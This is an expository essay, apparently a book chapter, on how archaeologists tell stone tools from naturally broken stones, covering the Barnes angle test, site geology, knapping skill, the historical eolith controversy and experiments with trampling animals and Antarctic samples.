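Alfred Barnes, a professor of electrical engineering and amateur archaeologist, wanted a test that did not depend on an expert's eye. He had sided with the defenders of the earliest claimed English tools, but changed his mind after a long study of human and mechanical flaking. His former opponent Hazzledine Warren recalled the change in *The Foundations of Prehistory*.

In a 1939 article, Barnes proposed measuring the "angle platform-scar", which he defined, according to Petch's *Alfred Schwartz Barnes and Technology*, as the angle between the surface that took the blow or pressure and the scar that the flake left. An analyst measures this angle through the stone of the core or tool, at many scars across the collection. By the usual account of the test, the collection counts as human work if no more than a quarter of the angles are obtuse, meaning 90 degrees or more.

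A knapper picks edges under 90 degrees because wider ones flake badly, while natural forces press and strike wherever stones happen to touch. LaFlam quotes Schick and Toth as saying that natural flaking produces angles that average close to 90 degrees. If those angles are spread evenly around the average, about half will be obtuse.

The test applies to a collection, and chance affects which scars end up in the sample. If the true share of obtuse angles is 25% and someone measures 100 scars, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling mistake, is

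**√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points**

A result of 30% is only 1.2 standard errors above the threshold. A collection whose true share was exactly at the threshold would give at least 30 obtuse angles in 100 about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%, so the true share could easily be on either side of the threshold. With about 300 scars, a gap of five percentage points would equal two standard errors.

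Even this assumes that the scars are independent. Five scars on one core come from the same block and probably the same agent, so they are likely to have similar angles. If the 100 scars come from 20 stones and the correlation between scars on the same stone is 0.3, the standard error rises from 4.3 points to 6.4. Measuring every scar on a few impressive pieces therefore gives less information than the same number of independent scars would.

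A threshold also discards information. It treats 24% and 2% alike, but 24% and 26% as different kinds of result. A likelihood ratio avoids this but requires the expected share of obtuse angles under each explanation. If, for illustration, that share is 50% for natural breakage and 15% for knapping, 30 obtuse angles in 100 independent scars would favour knapping by about 3 to 1. If these knappers typically left 20% instead, the same 30 angles would favour knapping by about 220 to 1. Uncertainty about what knappers at the site would have done can therefore matter more than sampling error.

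In bipolar knapping, the worker rests a cobble on an anvil stone and hits it from above, so that force enters at both ends. Hardaker (2009), in *Calico Redux*, objects that this routinely produces 90-degree angles, so the Barnes test would classify real artifacts as natural. Hardaker was defending Calico, a disputed Californian site where another archaeologist had used the test to argue against human work, but the objection holds generally. Bipolar knapping also leaves other signs, including crushed edges, splintered pieces and flake scars running in from both ends. The Lagar Velho team looked for them and found none. Where such signs are present, a high share of obtuse angles is poor evidence of natural breakage.

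The expected angles also depend on the type of rock. Barnes worked on flint, which fractures evenly. Quartz often breaks along internal flaws, so its angles depend on where the flaws lie as well as where the blow lands. The shape of the raw stone matters too, because a round cobble has no edge under 90 degrees until it breaks. No single threshold works for every rock type and shape, so the expected angles have to come from experiments on the local stone.

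### Where the stones lay

Marks on a stone show that something hit it, and the deposit where it was found helps show what could have. According to Schick and Toth, stones are likely to strike each other hard enough to flake at cliffs and waterfalls, in steep ravines, on alluvial fans (the spreads of gravel at the foot of mountain valleys) and under glaciers. A flake from any of these places needs strong additional evidence before it can be attributed to a knapper. The same flake in fine mud needs much less, since mud settles from water too slow to knock cobbles together. The flake could still have broken off upstream and arrived later, so the size of the other pieces matters as well.

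At Gona in Ethiopia, archaeologists found cores and flakes about 2.6 million years old in fine clay. Toth, Schick and Semaw (2006), in *The Oldowan*, report that heavy cores lay together with very small flakes and fragments. A current strong enough to carry the cores would have swept the small pieces away, so the mixture fits people working on the spot far better than it fits a river.

At Lagar Velho, by contrast, there were loose cobbles above the cliff, and the ground around the shelter was eroding rapidly at the time. Alonso-Fernández and colleagues conclude that the attributes of the stones are not enough to separate artifacts from geofacts at such a site, and that researchers must also consider the history of the deposit. A platform and a bulb would be good evidence of knapping at Gona but are very weak evidence under this cliff.

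Foreign stone is more helpful at the shelter, where the nearest known source of flint is 3.5 kilometres away. The team sampled the surrounding gravels at five places, taking at least 50 cobbles from each, and found no flint. That alone would not rule out a natural supply. Only 12 of the 1,848 stones in the collection were flint, and if flint were equally rare in the gravels, a sample of 250 cobbles would contain none about one time in five. The case against a natural supply is much stronger because wider surveys of the area have never found flint nodules in the local gravels, and all the flint in the collection was flakes and flake fragments. A cliff that shed flint should have dropped whole flint cobbles as well.

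*Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* indicates that toolmakers were already transporting stone at the beginning of the known record. The Oldowan is the early tradition of simple cores and flakes to which Gona belongs. Rivers and ice also move stone long distances, so researchers have to check the geology before concluding that toolmakers carried a foreign pebble.

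Hearths and bones can show that people were at a site, but not who broke a particular stone. In a layer above most of the Lagar Velho cobbles, earlier excavators found more than 600 stone artifacts clustered around a hearth. They refitted 35% of them, and two of the blocks had produced over 200 pieces, which is about as clear as evidence of knapping gets. Lower down, the excavators found plenty of burnt stone, but burnt cobbles also turned up in the layer with no human activity, so burning alone does not distinguish layers with human activity from those without.

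Burning can still help put events in order. If one half of a broken cobble is burnt and the other is not, the cobble broke before the fire. This mix of burnt and unburnt pieces appeared in 28 of the 45 refitted sets that contained burnt stone, including most of those that joined a single flake to its cobble. None of the five knapping sequences contained a burnt piece, perhaps because the knapping belonged to a different episode. With only five sequences, though, chance would produce that result about one time in twenty.

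### Skill as evidence

Knappers, unlike falling rocks, adjust their blows to the stone in front of them. If that adjustment leaves a trace, the trace is evidence of a goal-directed process.

One such adjustment is the angle of the hammer blow. In controlled experiments that hold everything else constant, an oblique blow detaches a smaller, shorter flake with a weaker bulb than a perpendicular blow to the platform. It also needs less force and is less likely to crush the edge. An oblique blow tilts the cone inside the stone, and Li, Reeves and colleagues (2023) used this effect in *Did Early Pleistocene hominins control hammer strike angles when making stone tools?* They measured the "bulb angle", the angle in profile between the platform and the cone's surface on the bulb. If the full cone opens at an angle α, a perpendicular blow should in theory give a bulb angle of 90° + α/2, and a blow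 oblique enough to push the cone right up against the platform should give α. For a 130° cone, for example, these angles would be 155° and 130°.

Li and colleagues compared 486 flakes from 12 sites at Koobi Fora in Kenya, dating from about 1.95 to 1.4 million years ago, with flakes from Roc de Marsal, a French cave where Neanderthals had worked. If toolmakers were controlling the blow, the bulb angle should vary with platform depth, edge steepness and flake size. These links grew stronger over time at Koobi Fora, and the Neanderthal flakes showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues infer that by about 1.5 million years ago toolmakers were systematically matching the angle of the blow to the platform.

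Physics could produce some of these links without any control by the knapper, because certain combinations of blow and platform never detach a flake and so leave nothing to measure. But most of the Koobi Fora tools were basalt, so this effect should have been much the same throughout, and it does not easily explain why the links strengthened over time. The weaker links at older sites are not evidence against human work there, since a toolmaker can get sharp flakes without having mastered this particular adjustment.

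Captive apes show what less skilled knapping looks like when the maker is known. Toth and colleagues studied two bonobos, Kanzi and his half-sister Panbanisha, who had learned to strike flakes and use them to cut a rope or membrane to reach food. Kanzi had been knapping for ten years and Panbanisha for four. The researchers gave them volcanic cobbles from the same ancient river gravels that the Gona toolmakers had used, and Toth and Schick flaked a matching set themselves, so the rock was the same across all the groups.

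The bonobos struck at about 3.7 metres a second, compared with 7.1 for expert humans. With a hammer of the same weight, that is roughly a quarter of the energy. The bonobos' flakes were often wider than they were long, while the human flakes were more often long. Some of the bonobos' cores had heavily battered edges, probably from blows that failed to detach a flake. On most features that seemed to reflect skill, the Gona pieces either matched the human set or fell between the human and bonobo sets.

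The comparison is limited because it involved only two apes and two people. The Gona toolmakers had also started work on their cobbles elsewhere and probably carried off many of the best flakes, so what they left behind is an incomplete record of what they could do. Toth and colleagues made some more heavily worked cores to allow for this.

The force of a blow doesn't indicate whether a knapper struck it. A falling stone reaches the experts' hammer speed after about 2.6 metres, and the bonobos' after only 0.7, so a stone falling from a low cliff can hit as hard as a trained adult. But falling stones have no tendency to hit good cobbles (only about one in fifty at Gona was suitable) or to strike the sharp edge repeatedly.

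Crude knapping is the hardest to recognise because it shows little of that tendency, leaves no repeated forms and leaves few scars to put in order. Toth and colleagues thought archaeologists would clearly recognise some of the bonobos' individual pieces as artifacts, but suggested calling the whole collection "Pre-Oldowan". Wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil also produce flakes, but unintentionally, which makes recognition harder still.

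The absence of skill is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose that long, orderly sequences of flakes appear in 40% of the collections people made and 1% of natural ones. Finding such a sequence multiplies the odds of human work by 40, but failing to find one multiplies them by only about 0.6, because many human collections lack one too. The knappers at Lagar Velho were modern humans who lived when people elsewhere in Portugal were making fine blades, yet they worked even good flint in the same simple way as the local quartzite. They may have done so because they needed a sharp edge for only a few minutes.

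Toth and colleagues suggest that the bonobos' level of skill may match an early stage of toolmaking that nobody has yet discovered. If there was such a stage, archaeologists may already have found some of its tools and misclassified them as geofacts.

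## The eolith dispute

Archaeologists have made the opposite mistake. From about 1880 to 1930, many took naturally broken flints, called eoliths, for the first tools anyone had made. Supporters and critics of this view examined the same stones and recorded their reasons in private letters and in print, so we can see where the inference went wrong. O'Connor (2003), in *The making of the British early Palaeolithic, 1880-1960*, follows the British argument through those letters.

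The earliest claims came from France, where in 1867 the Abbé Bourgeois presented chipped flints from Miocene beds at Thenay, which are more than five million years old. Gabriel de Mortillet, a leading prehistorian, accepted the flints, and by 1883 he had given their maker a scientific name, *Anthropopithecus bourgeoisii*, although the flints were the only evidence that it had existed.

### Crude stones on the Kent Plateau

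Benjamin Harrison kept the village shop at Ightham in Kent and collected stone tools. In 1879 he met a neighbour, Joseph Prestwich, Professor of Geology at Oxford, who pointed out where the old river gravels lay. Harrison realised that some of his finds came from higher up. Rivers cut downwards, so gravel left high above a valley is usually older than gravel near the bottom. Harrison began to search higher ground, and in 1885 he reached the chalk plateau of the North Downs, where he collected flints with a deep brown stain and rough chipping along the edges.

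Harrison accepted these flints as tools in 1886 and Prestwich did in 1888, and after that they became less strict about which flints they accepted. In September 1890 Harrison wrote in his diary that Prestwich had pressed him to take home pieces that a few months earlier Prestwich would have thought too doubtful to keep.

In papers of 1889 and 1891, Prestwich argued that the plateau gravels were older than the present river valleys and might date from before the ice age. In 1892 he wrote that he thought the character of the stones suited that age. Most were natural fragments with slight trimming along the edge, and few showed any special design. Prehistorians widely believed that workmanship had improved over time, so the first tools should be crude. John Evans, the leading British authority on stone tools, and the geologist William Boyd Dawkins rejected the finds. Critics took the stones'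 crudeness as a sign that nobody had made them.

Prestwich was comparing early tools with later ones, whereas the critics were comparing early tools with naturally broken stones. Crudeness does favour an early tool over a later one. But if 95% of the earliest tools and 99% of naturally chipped flints were crude (both figures are invented), crudeness would have a likelihood ratio of 0.96, very slightly against a maker. Crudeness can help to date a tool, but other evidence is needed to establish that the stone is a tool.

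Prestwich was right to expect that simpler tools came before hand-axes, as the cores and flakes found at Gona show. This makes it likely that crude early tools exist somewhere, but not that a particular crude stone in Kent is one.

Prestwich sorted the eoliths into three groups: stones with little modification, more definite forms such as scrapers, and a few that resembled tools from the valley gravels. Harrison sorted them by use. Evans asked him whether he had never been struck by the "absolute uselessness" of such flints as tools, and Harrison looked for uses in travellers' reports. He suggested that some were "body stones", like those that people in the East Indies and Australasia rubbed on the hard skin of their feet. His friend Worthington Smith sent him a drawing of a "Combination Shin-scraper" captioned "Am I not an eolith and a brickbat". In a note on these types, Ellen and Muthana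 quote a later critic, MacAlister, who thought it absurd that any human of that age would have needed 17 specialised implements.

The reports about body stones were at least independent of the Kent flints. They showed that people might use a rough stone in this way, but not that early people in Kent had done so or would have chipped a flint to that shape for the purpose.

Harrison may also have left out some awkward finds. In 1957 the archaeologist O. G. S. Crawford wrote that Harrison had found many hand-axes in the plateau gravels and had concealed them because he thought they would make the eoliths less interesting. This was hearsay, which Crawford thought came from Harrison's son, although Crawford had also owned a hand-axe from the high downs. If the story is true, Harrison concealed far better evidence of people than any eolith, but also evidence that later toolmakers had crossed the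 plateau. Most of the eoliths came from the surface, so a mixture of natural stones and later tools was a serious possibility. Prestwich knew of some later tools among the eoliths and suggested that passing toolmakers had dropped them.

### Eoliths from a cement works

At first the critics looked for marks on the stones, such as bulbs of percussion and sharp cutting edges. By the end of the century some suspected that natural forces could leave those marks too, and began to study those forces. The archaeologist Donald Grayson, whose 1986 study O'Connor draws on, treats this work as an early example of "middle-range" research, in which archaeologists study how observable processes leave traces in order to interpret old traces. He describes how the competition for more convincing proofs made the question increasingly technical.

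In 1905 the Paris palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described eoliths from a cement works at Guerville, near Mantes. A machine there stirred chalk and clay in water with turning metal rakes, and the flint nodules in the chalk knocked against the rakes and each other. After 29 hours, some of the flints had chips and notches like those on eoliths. Boule thought a torrent might do the same.

Aimé Rutot, a curator at the natural history museum in Brussels, was the main defender of eoliths on the Continent. In the subtitle of *Les industries primitives. Défense des éolithes* (1902), he claimed that natural actions cannot produce effects like deliberate retouch, the fine chipping that shapes or resharpens an edge. If so, retouch alone would prove that a stone had a maker.

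Rutot answered Boule in *Toujours les éolithes* before studying the Mantes flints. He asked why, if torrents made eoliths, nobody had shown him a torrent doing it, and joked that ice-age torrents must have run for exactly 29 hours. He also argued that the machine, given suitable flakes, would produce imitation hand-axes and Neolithic tools, so Boule's reasoning would abolish all of prehistory. He added that machines make nails and cloth, but nobody concludes that people never made them by hand.

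That comparison is fair, because a second possible cause does not rule out the first. But it was not enough to defend the claim in Rutot's subtitle, because the tank produced edges with something like retouch even though nothing in it was aiming to make an edge.

Rutot had a better argument against torrents as the cause. Many eoliths with fresh, unworn edges lay on beds of clay and flint that no river had disturbed. He also pointed out that in twenty years of searching, nobody in Belgium had found anything like an eolith in the older gravels, including those at the base of the Eocene. Eoliths turned up only in beds young enough for an intelligent maker to have existed.

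The following year, Rutot (1906) made a proper comparison in *Éolithes et pseudo-éolithes*. He and the German specialist Hans Hahne examined flints from chalk mills on the island of Rügen, which Hahne had matched to the Mantes pieces, and Rutot then visited cement works in Belgium. He found that very few of the machine-chipped flints looked like tools. Those that did were small and chipped around all their edges instead of only the useful ones. Many flints had "absurd" retouch on the wrong face, and repeated blows had covered the larger ones with tiny circular cracks, up to twenty per square centimetre at one works.

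A flint that had spent hours in violent water should have circular cracks, and Rutot's eoliths had few or none. This was good evidence against violent water as their cause, but not against other natural processes.

The absurd pieces were less persuasive, because everything in the tank counted as the machine's work, while a stone in an eolith bed counted as an eolith only if it looked useful. Rutot said it was generally easy to tell used stones from unused ones. He could therefore class any stone with senseless chipping as unused, and the eoliths would look sensible however they had formed.

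Rutot also interpreted one feature in opposite ways. In 1905 he attributed the right-angled edges of many Kent eoliths to heavy use, since repeated resharpening blunts an edge. In 1906 he listed edges chipped back to a right angle among the signs that the machine had chipped a stone. Barnes later based his test on such angles.

Rutot withdrew some of his own specimens, nodules from Flanders with chipped ends, because accidental knocks and deliberate hammering would leave them looking the same. He also weakened his case by reporting that cart wheels on roads near Spiennes in Belgium gave loose flint flakes a regular retouch just like that of real Neolithic scrapers. He could get the same effect by holding a flake firmly and passing a heavy, rounded stone along its edge.

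### Pressure under the ground

The geologist Hazzledine Warren argued in 1905 that shifting ground slides heavy stones over the sharp edges of buried flints. He described six natural processes that could have produced eoliths, reported experiments with pressure, and concluded that differences between groups of eoliths reflected local geology rather than cultures of different ages. In an experiment published in 1914, he attached pebbles to the underside of a weighted sled and dragged it over flints held in a wooden frame with their edges sticking out.

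Fred Haward, an engineer who had learned to chip flint from the gunflint makers of Brandon in Suffolk, described a process he called "chip and slide". One flint stays still while another stone moves across it under a heavy load and takes chips off the edge.

Many eoliths have a neat row of small scars that all start from the same face. Rutot attributed these scars to somebody scraping repeatedly in one direction. Warren, in *The Study of Flint Flaking*, attributed them to what he called the planes of least resistance. A split nodule has one flat face and one rounded one, and flakes come away much more easily when the force acts on the flat face and the crack runs up the rounded side. Most blows that remove a chip will therefore remove it in the same direction, even though blows may arrive from anywhere. Warren recommended dropping pebbles of known weight onto split nodules from a measured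 height, so that the experimenter could calculate the energy of each blow.

Suppose a flint has ten scars along one edge. If chips were equally likely to come off either face, the probability that all ten would come off the same face is 1 in 512. If the flint's shape makes one face nine times as likely as the other (an invented figure), the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A one-sided row that looks like strong evidence of a maker under the first assumption is therefore weak evidence under the second. Warren wrote of blind forces "producing a selective result, as if under the guidance of intelligent design".

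He also looked for flints that had broken where they lay. The best evidence was two stones still in contact, one of them flaked, with all the chips in place. A flint from Niton on the Isle of Wight came close. It was in a lump of clay 2 feet 9 inches below the top of a burial mound, and only about a millimetre of clay separated a large flake from the block it had come from. Small scars along the flake's edge made it a passable scraper. Warren did not know whether the flint had broken in the mound or earlier, because the mound's builders could have dug up the lump and thrown it in.

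In 1910 the French prehistorian Henri Breuil described a bed of such flints at Belle Assise, north of Paris. They lay between the chalk and a layer of sand more than 55 million years old. No plausible toolmaker existed then, so the prior odds of human work were close to zero, and the flints were effectively a sample of what natural processes can produce.

In *Sur la présence d'éolithes à la base de l'Éogène parisien*, Breuil (1910) explains how he collected the flints. He dug without metal tools and rejected any flint that a workman's pick might have touched. Slight deposits of iron or manganese distinguished old breaks from fresh ones. He also invited other prehistorians to collect flints themselves. One of them, Victor Commont, then found similar pieces at the same level elsewhere in Picardy.

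The flints included apparent scrapers, borers and cores, and flakes with very clear bulbs. Their sharp edges showed that water had not rolled them, and the breaks did not look like frost damage. The pieces of many broken nodules still lay together. These eolith-like flints came from sand that geologists then placed at the base of the Eocene, the sort of find that Rutot had said was missing.

Breuil acknowledged that he had selected the pieces he illustrated from a very large number. The Belle Assise finds therefore showed that natural pressure could produce convincing "tools", but not how often it did. This was enough to refute the claim that a bulb or a retouched edge proved human work. William Sollas, professor of geology at Oxford, added a last-minute note to his book *Ancient Hunters* (1911), calling the eoliths "the story of an exploded hypothesis".

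### The flints under the Crag

By then, new eoliths were in dispute. In October 1909 James Reid Moir, who worked in his father's tailoring business in Ipswich, found chipped flints in a local brickfield. He called them pre-palaeoliths. They came from the base of the Red Crag, a shelly sand older than the local glacial deposits. The biologist Ray Lankester became his patron and presented the finds to the Royal Society in 1912.

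Lankester relied most on one repeated form, the "rostro-carinate", a flint with a keel and a point like an eagle's beak. He thought so many stones of the same type must have been made deliberately. In 1914 he published an 18-page description of one specimen from near Norwich. Haward replied with a detailed account of how natural pressure could have flaked it along lines of least resistance. In *A Natural "Eolith" Factory beneath the Thanet Sand*, Warren (1920) described a bed at Grays in Essex where the chalk had dissolved from below and the settling flints had chipped each other. The bed held the notches and scrapers familiar from Kent, as well as larger, more advanced forms, including rostro-carinates.

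Moir ran his own experiments, partly because Lankester urged him to. He shook ten broken flints in a sack to represent a beach or river, and found that flakes came off at varying angles, whereas a person strikes at a fairly constant angle. To answer Breuil, he packed flints and sand into a letter press, a screw press for copying documents, and tightened it. The sand protected the flints, and since sand covered the flint bed at one of his main sites, he concluded that pressure had not broken the flints there. He also examined flints from an Eocene bed near Ipswich. They had false bulbs but no striking platforms, retouch or definite forms, so he thought them quite unlike his pre-palaeoliths.

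The comparison with the Eocene flints was reasonable in principle, but one bed can't represent everything nature does to flint. Belle Assise was about the same age and had many retouched flints. Breuil later wrote that he had shown its best pieces to Moir, who would not deny that they were human work.

Many of Moir's flints had no bulb. He argued that the gunflint makers at Brandon could split a nodule and leave a flat surface, and that early people would have wanted flat stones for dressing skins. Haward, who knew the Brandon knappers well, answered that most human blows leave a bulb, while heavy natural pressure removes large flakes with an almost flat one. Moir had no independent evidence that anyone dressed skins this way before the Crag was deposited. He had inferred the purpose from the stones it was meant to explain, and Sober warns against inferring a designer's goals in this way.

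Warren proposed a fairer test. If people had made the eoliths, the stones should become more advanced in later deposits, whatever the local geology. If natural forces had made them, their form should depend on those forces. He reported that earlier deposits did not consistently contain the more primitive eoliths.

Moir, however, believed he could see progress. He traced a line from the Kent eoliths through the rostro-carinates to the hand-axe. Later he traced two lines, which he and Lankester named after the plaice and the skate because the stones seemed to flatten in the same ways as those fish had as they evolved. But he had found many of his groups mixed in a single deposit and separated them by colour, surface and style of chipping. Sorting stones from crude to fine and then assigning the crude ones to an earlier time guarantees a sequence of improvement, even if nobody made any of them.

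Lankester doubted parts of the case but not its conclusion. He told Moir privately that conditions in a sack differed from those in a torrent or in water carrying ice. When Moir linked the new flints to the Kent eoliths, Lankester objected that a rough tool is often later than a more elaborate one. He also told Moir to avoid the word "eolith" because people took anyone who used it for a fool. He later came to support Moir's line of descent from the rostro-carinate to the hand-axe.

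At a Royal Society reception in 1912, Dawkins told Lankester that he would not attribute the flints to people unless Lankester could show that natural forces could not possibly have produced them. Lankester called this a "preposterous & unscientific attitude". He was wrong to think that people had made the flints, but he was right to reject Dawkins's test. Even a hand-axe would fail it, because nobody can prove that nature could never have made a given stone.

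### Imitating nature or learning how flint breaks

Moir thought an experiment should reproduce natural conditions and show their effects. Haward answered that "Nature does not confine stones in a sack", and that a few trials could not match the pressure of a glacier. Haward and Warren used experiments to learn how flint responds to different forces, then looked for the same results in the ground, where the forces had been natural. Warren warned that anyone who tried to imitate nature would sink into a "quagmire of fallacies", and in *The Foundations of Prehistory* he added that natural agencies act on too much material for too long for anyone to copy them.

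Moir's negative results show how hard it is to rule out a natural origin by experiment. If natural battering produced one convincing eolith in every 1,000 flints, a trial with ten flints would produce none 99% of the time. Finding none is almost as probable if nature makes eoliths at that rate as if it never makes them, so it is hardly evidence either way. Producing one would be stronger evidence, but only that natural battering can make them.

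Moir's side made a similar complaint about Warren. In 1912 Warren exhibited flints that he had chipped by pressing them together, and Moir, in *Flint Implements of Early Man*, worried that visitors had got a false idea of what pressure can do. In a second letter, F. J. Bennett mocked the exhibits as "home-made natural eoliths". Bennett had a point, because a person had chosen where to press, so the flints from Grays and Belle Assise mattered more than the ones Warren made.

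Moir, in *Natural Eolith Factory beneath the Thanet Sand*, dismissed the flints from both places as haphazard. He added that Warren's methods could just as easily turn up natural "palaeolith factories" and discredit genuine tools. Rutot had made the same argument. But Warren relied on the whole range of forms, which he found in the same combinations among the natural flints and the eoliths. The argument would be a good one if he had relied on a few chance resemblances.

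He even allowed that a few eoliths might be better than any flint that was certainly natural. Collectors had gathered huge numbers of eoliths, while flints with proof of a natural origin were scarce. If the same process had made 10,000 eoliths and 100 proven natural flints, the best piece would be an eolith 99% of the time, because there were more of them.

### Judging by eye

Many people who knew flint well judged the stones by eye. In *The Riddle of the Old Stones*, a companion who searched the plateau with Harrison for ten years recalls finding "a good stare" instructive. Rutot thought that machine-made flints were recognizable at a glance, because they looked dirty and battered while true eoliths looked clean and glossy.

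Warren suspected that the gloss on many eoliths was misleading people. Flints that have broken underground usually have dull surfaces, while many eoliths have a patina that reflects light and makes the scars stand out. A patina forms after the stone has broken, so it is not evidence of what broke it. To test his suspicion, Warren crushed flints mechanically, gave them an artificial patina and shine, and showed them to experienced archaeologists. The shine made the archaeologists more inclined to see the flints as human work, but Warren gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

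In 2007 and 2008, Ellen and Muthana asked volunteers to sort unworked flints from the classic eolith deposits in Kent and specimens that the Maidstone Museum had labelled as eoliths. Their sorting showed that the volunteers selected for form and recognised patterns, and that their cultural experience influenced what they recognised. They also worked out what an object might be for by holding it and moving it about.

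The experiments with modern volunteers make Harrison's tool types easier to understand, though they can't show exactly what he was thinking. With enough broken flints to choose from, some will fit any hand. One that also has a notch where a finger might go feels like a tool, and a collector who keeps such stones will soon have a series of them. Rutot described notches on the sides of his scrapers that he took to mark exactly where the maker's thumb and forefinger had gone.

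### What changed minds

In September 1912 Boule and Breuil came to Ipswich to see the flints from under the Crag. Lankester, who planned the visit, kept other geologists away and told Moir which subjects not to raise. He showed the visitors his best rostro-carinates, but both men thought the flints were natural. Lankester had called them "intelligent men & experts" before the visit, but afterwards he called them "two hasty foreigners".

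Breuil changed his mind in 1920 because of a different set of stones, though he still rejected the rostro-carinates. At Foxhall Hall, near Ipswich, Moir had found two layers of flakes within the Crag. The flakes lay in sand and did not touch one another, so they could hardly have chipped each other there. Breuil's former student Miles Burkitt recorded that Breuil was persuaded by fairly long, flat flakes with bulbs, trimmed edges, and no scratches of the kind that a sliding stone would leave along the trimming. No single feature was enough, but Breuil thought the combination made human work almost certain.

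This reasoning was much better than Lankester's, but it still seems to have led to the wrong answer. Mark White, an archaeologist who examined the Foxhall flakes more recently, saw no sign of human work in them. The flakes could have broken elsewhere and reached the sand later. The lack of scratches was evidence against a sliding stone having broken them, but not against a direct knock.

Breuil's opinion persuaded others. Sollas had attacked the rostro-carinates in 1913 but had already accepted them by 1915, and he had then presented one of Moir's flints with one remaining objection. He told Dawkins that Breuil's decision had removed that objection, so he had joined Breuil and the rest. Warren admitted that the change of opinion among so many high authorities was a severe shock, and he delayed giving his own view. A commission of prehistorians visited in 1922 and decided that Moir's flints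 were very different from the natural ones at Grays.

The number of converts made the evidence look stronger than it was. Ten experts who reach the same conclusion independently are much stronger evidence than one expert and nine who follow. Sollas's letter shows that at least some of the agreement came from following others. Similarly, a bulb and a platform made by the same blow are not two separate pieces of evidence.

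Barnes's conversion was different because it followed his own long study of flaking. He began the study soon after his last public debate with Warren, which Warren had ended by saying that time would prove who was right. According to Warren, others changed their views without announcing it, though many still disagreed with him. Lankester and Moir never conceded. O'Connor thinks the dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides were asking different questions. The believers assumed that humans had worked the stones and classified them by type and age, while the sceptics studied how stone fractures and had no interest in the classification.

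In about 1948, when Warren was in his seventies, he went back to the bed beneath the Red Crag at Dovercourt in Essex. He dug out every stone from ten square feet at one spot and took all 150 home. He recorded their wear and patina, and compared the amount of wear with the number of flake scars. Unlike most of the famous specimens on both sides, these stones had not been selected, so they could begin to show how often a natural flint looks like a tool.

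## What nature produces unaided, and the sites still in dispute

Warren's 150 stones came from a single bed in Essex, and a wider sample of naturally broken stones is hard to choose. People or other primates have lived almost everywhere that stone breaks, so someone has to judge which pieces are natural before using them to learn what natural pieces look like. Peacock's natural group, made up of collectors' eoliths, had this weakness.

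### Stones from a continent without toolmakers

Antarctica avoids the problem, because no early human or other primate ever reached it. *Antarctica as a ‘natural laboratory’ for the critical assessment* (Eren, Bebber and colleagues, 2023) proposed building a baseline there. As a first step, the team searched the Polar Rock Repository in Ohio, which holds nearly 59,000 samples from Antarctica and elsewhere. They asked to see chert, basalt, obsidian and other rocks that toolmakers used, and found several dozen pieces that an archaeologist could mistake for artifacts. They published only 14, all free of the fresh marks that a geologist's hammer might have left.

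Some of the 14 show more than the effects of a single blow, so even patterned scars do not prove that a knapper made them. One is a large flake with a platform, a bulb and a sharp edge around the rest of it. On another, scars on both faces meet in a wavy edge, and Eren and colleagues think archaeologists would have called it a biface, a tool flaked on two faces, if it had come from a site. A careful analyst might notice, though, that its scars lack the clear hollows that bulbs leave. A third stone has scars running inwards from around its edge on both faces, like what archaeologists call a discoid core. A fourth has opposing scars and cones of percussion, like a bipolar core.

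The collection's 14 in 59,000 does not show how often nature produces such patterns, because geologists gathered the samples for other purposes and nobody recorded whether a stone came from the foot of a cliff, a beach or the edge of a glacier. In *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'?*, Eren, Lycett and colleagues (2025) added a second collection, from West Antarctica, which the British Antarctic Survey keeps in Cambridge. It has a similar variety of rocks and forms, and the same gap in its records. To get a usable baseline, someone would have to count all the broken stones at known spots, including the ordinary ones, and that will take years of fieldwork.

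### Hooves, surf and frost

Experiments already supply some counts, but only for the process the experimenters set up. In *Trampling experiments in the search for the earliest Americans*, Lopinot and Ray (2007) investigated what had chipped some cobbles and pebbles at Big Eddy in Missouri. The stones came from layers older than Clovis, the culture of about 13,000 years ago that archaeologists long took to be the first in the Americas. Handlers led two elephants over a pit of gravel. A trial with bison went less well because the skittish animals would not walk across on demand, though at least one seems to have rolled on the stones. Lopinot and Ray concluded that large mammals crossing gravel bars had probably chipped the Big Eddy stones.

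Horses and donkeys trim their own hooves against hard surfaces. In *Equids can also make stone artefacts* (2021), Domínguez-Solera, Maíllo-Fernández and colleagues let three donkeys and a mare do this on flint and quartzite. Some of the resulting flakes had several of the marks on a standard checklist, and the cores looked as if someone had made them using the bipolar technique.

| Process | What researchers did or saw | What it produced | Artifact marks |
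|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants walking | Two elephants crossed more than 4,300 pebbles and cobbles 50 times | 228 modified stones, 94 flakes over 1 cm and many smaller ones | Flakes, chipped cobbles |
| Bison rolling | 3,300 pebbles and cobbles lay in a bison enclosure for five days | 34 modified stones; longest flake 1.5 cm | Flakes, chipped cobbles |
| Equids trimming hooves | Three donkeys had access to stones for 52 days, a mare for two | 15 complete flakes, 6 broken flakes, 6 flake fragments, 5 chunks, 5 cores and many chips | Platforms, bulbs, scars of earlier flakes, bipolar-like cores |
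| Surf | Field visits to basalt in Northern Ireland and quartzite in South Africa | No count | Conchoidal scars, sharp edges |
| Rockfall | Field visit to a quartzite conglomerate cliff in Brazil | No count | Clear flake scars on cobbles |
| Frost | 400 stones lay on cold, high ground for five years | One shattered stone | None reported |

The elephants took about 200 steps on the gravel, making roughly one flake over a centimetre long for every two steps and modifying about 5% of the stones. Eren and colleagues point out that whole herds may have crossed the same gravel for thousands of years. The equids made flakes more slowly, at about one complete flake for every ten days an animal spent with the stones.

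Domínguez-Solera and colleagues could refit all the pieces the equids broke, and most of the natural flakes in Oman still lay against their cobbles or would fit back onto them. So refits are good evidence of a knapper only when the order of the blows is hard to explain without one, as with the cobble at Lagar Velho that somebody turned between blows.

In the frost trial, one of 400 stones broke in five years. That is one break per 2,000 stone-years, and at that rate about 39% of the stones would break within 1,000 years. Because the estimate rests on a single break, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 1% to 94%.

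Schick and Toth wrote in 1994 that misleading natural stones "are few and far between". Eren and colleagues, however, think sharp natural stones are common in many kinds of place. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a stone's chance of breaking differs so much between a surf beach and a bed of lake mud that an average over both is of little use at either. Naturally broken stones also turn up at genuine sites. At Sare-Abururu in Kenya, excavators found, among Oldowan tools, a cobble that had split naturally into five sharp fragments.

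All these counts are of stones that broke or changed. Judging a disputed collection requires knowing how many such stones a specialist would mistake for artifacts without knowing where they came from, and none of the counts measures this.

### What a large enough pile contains

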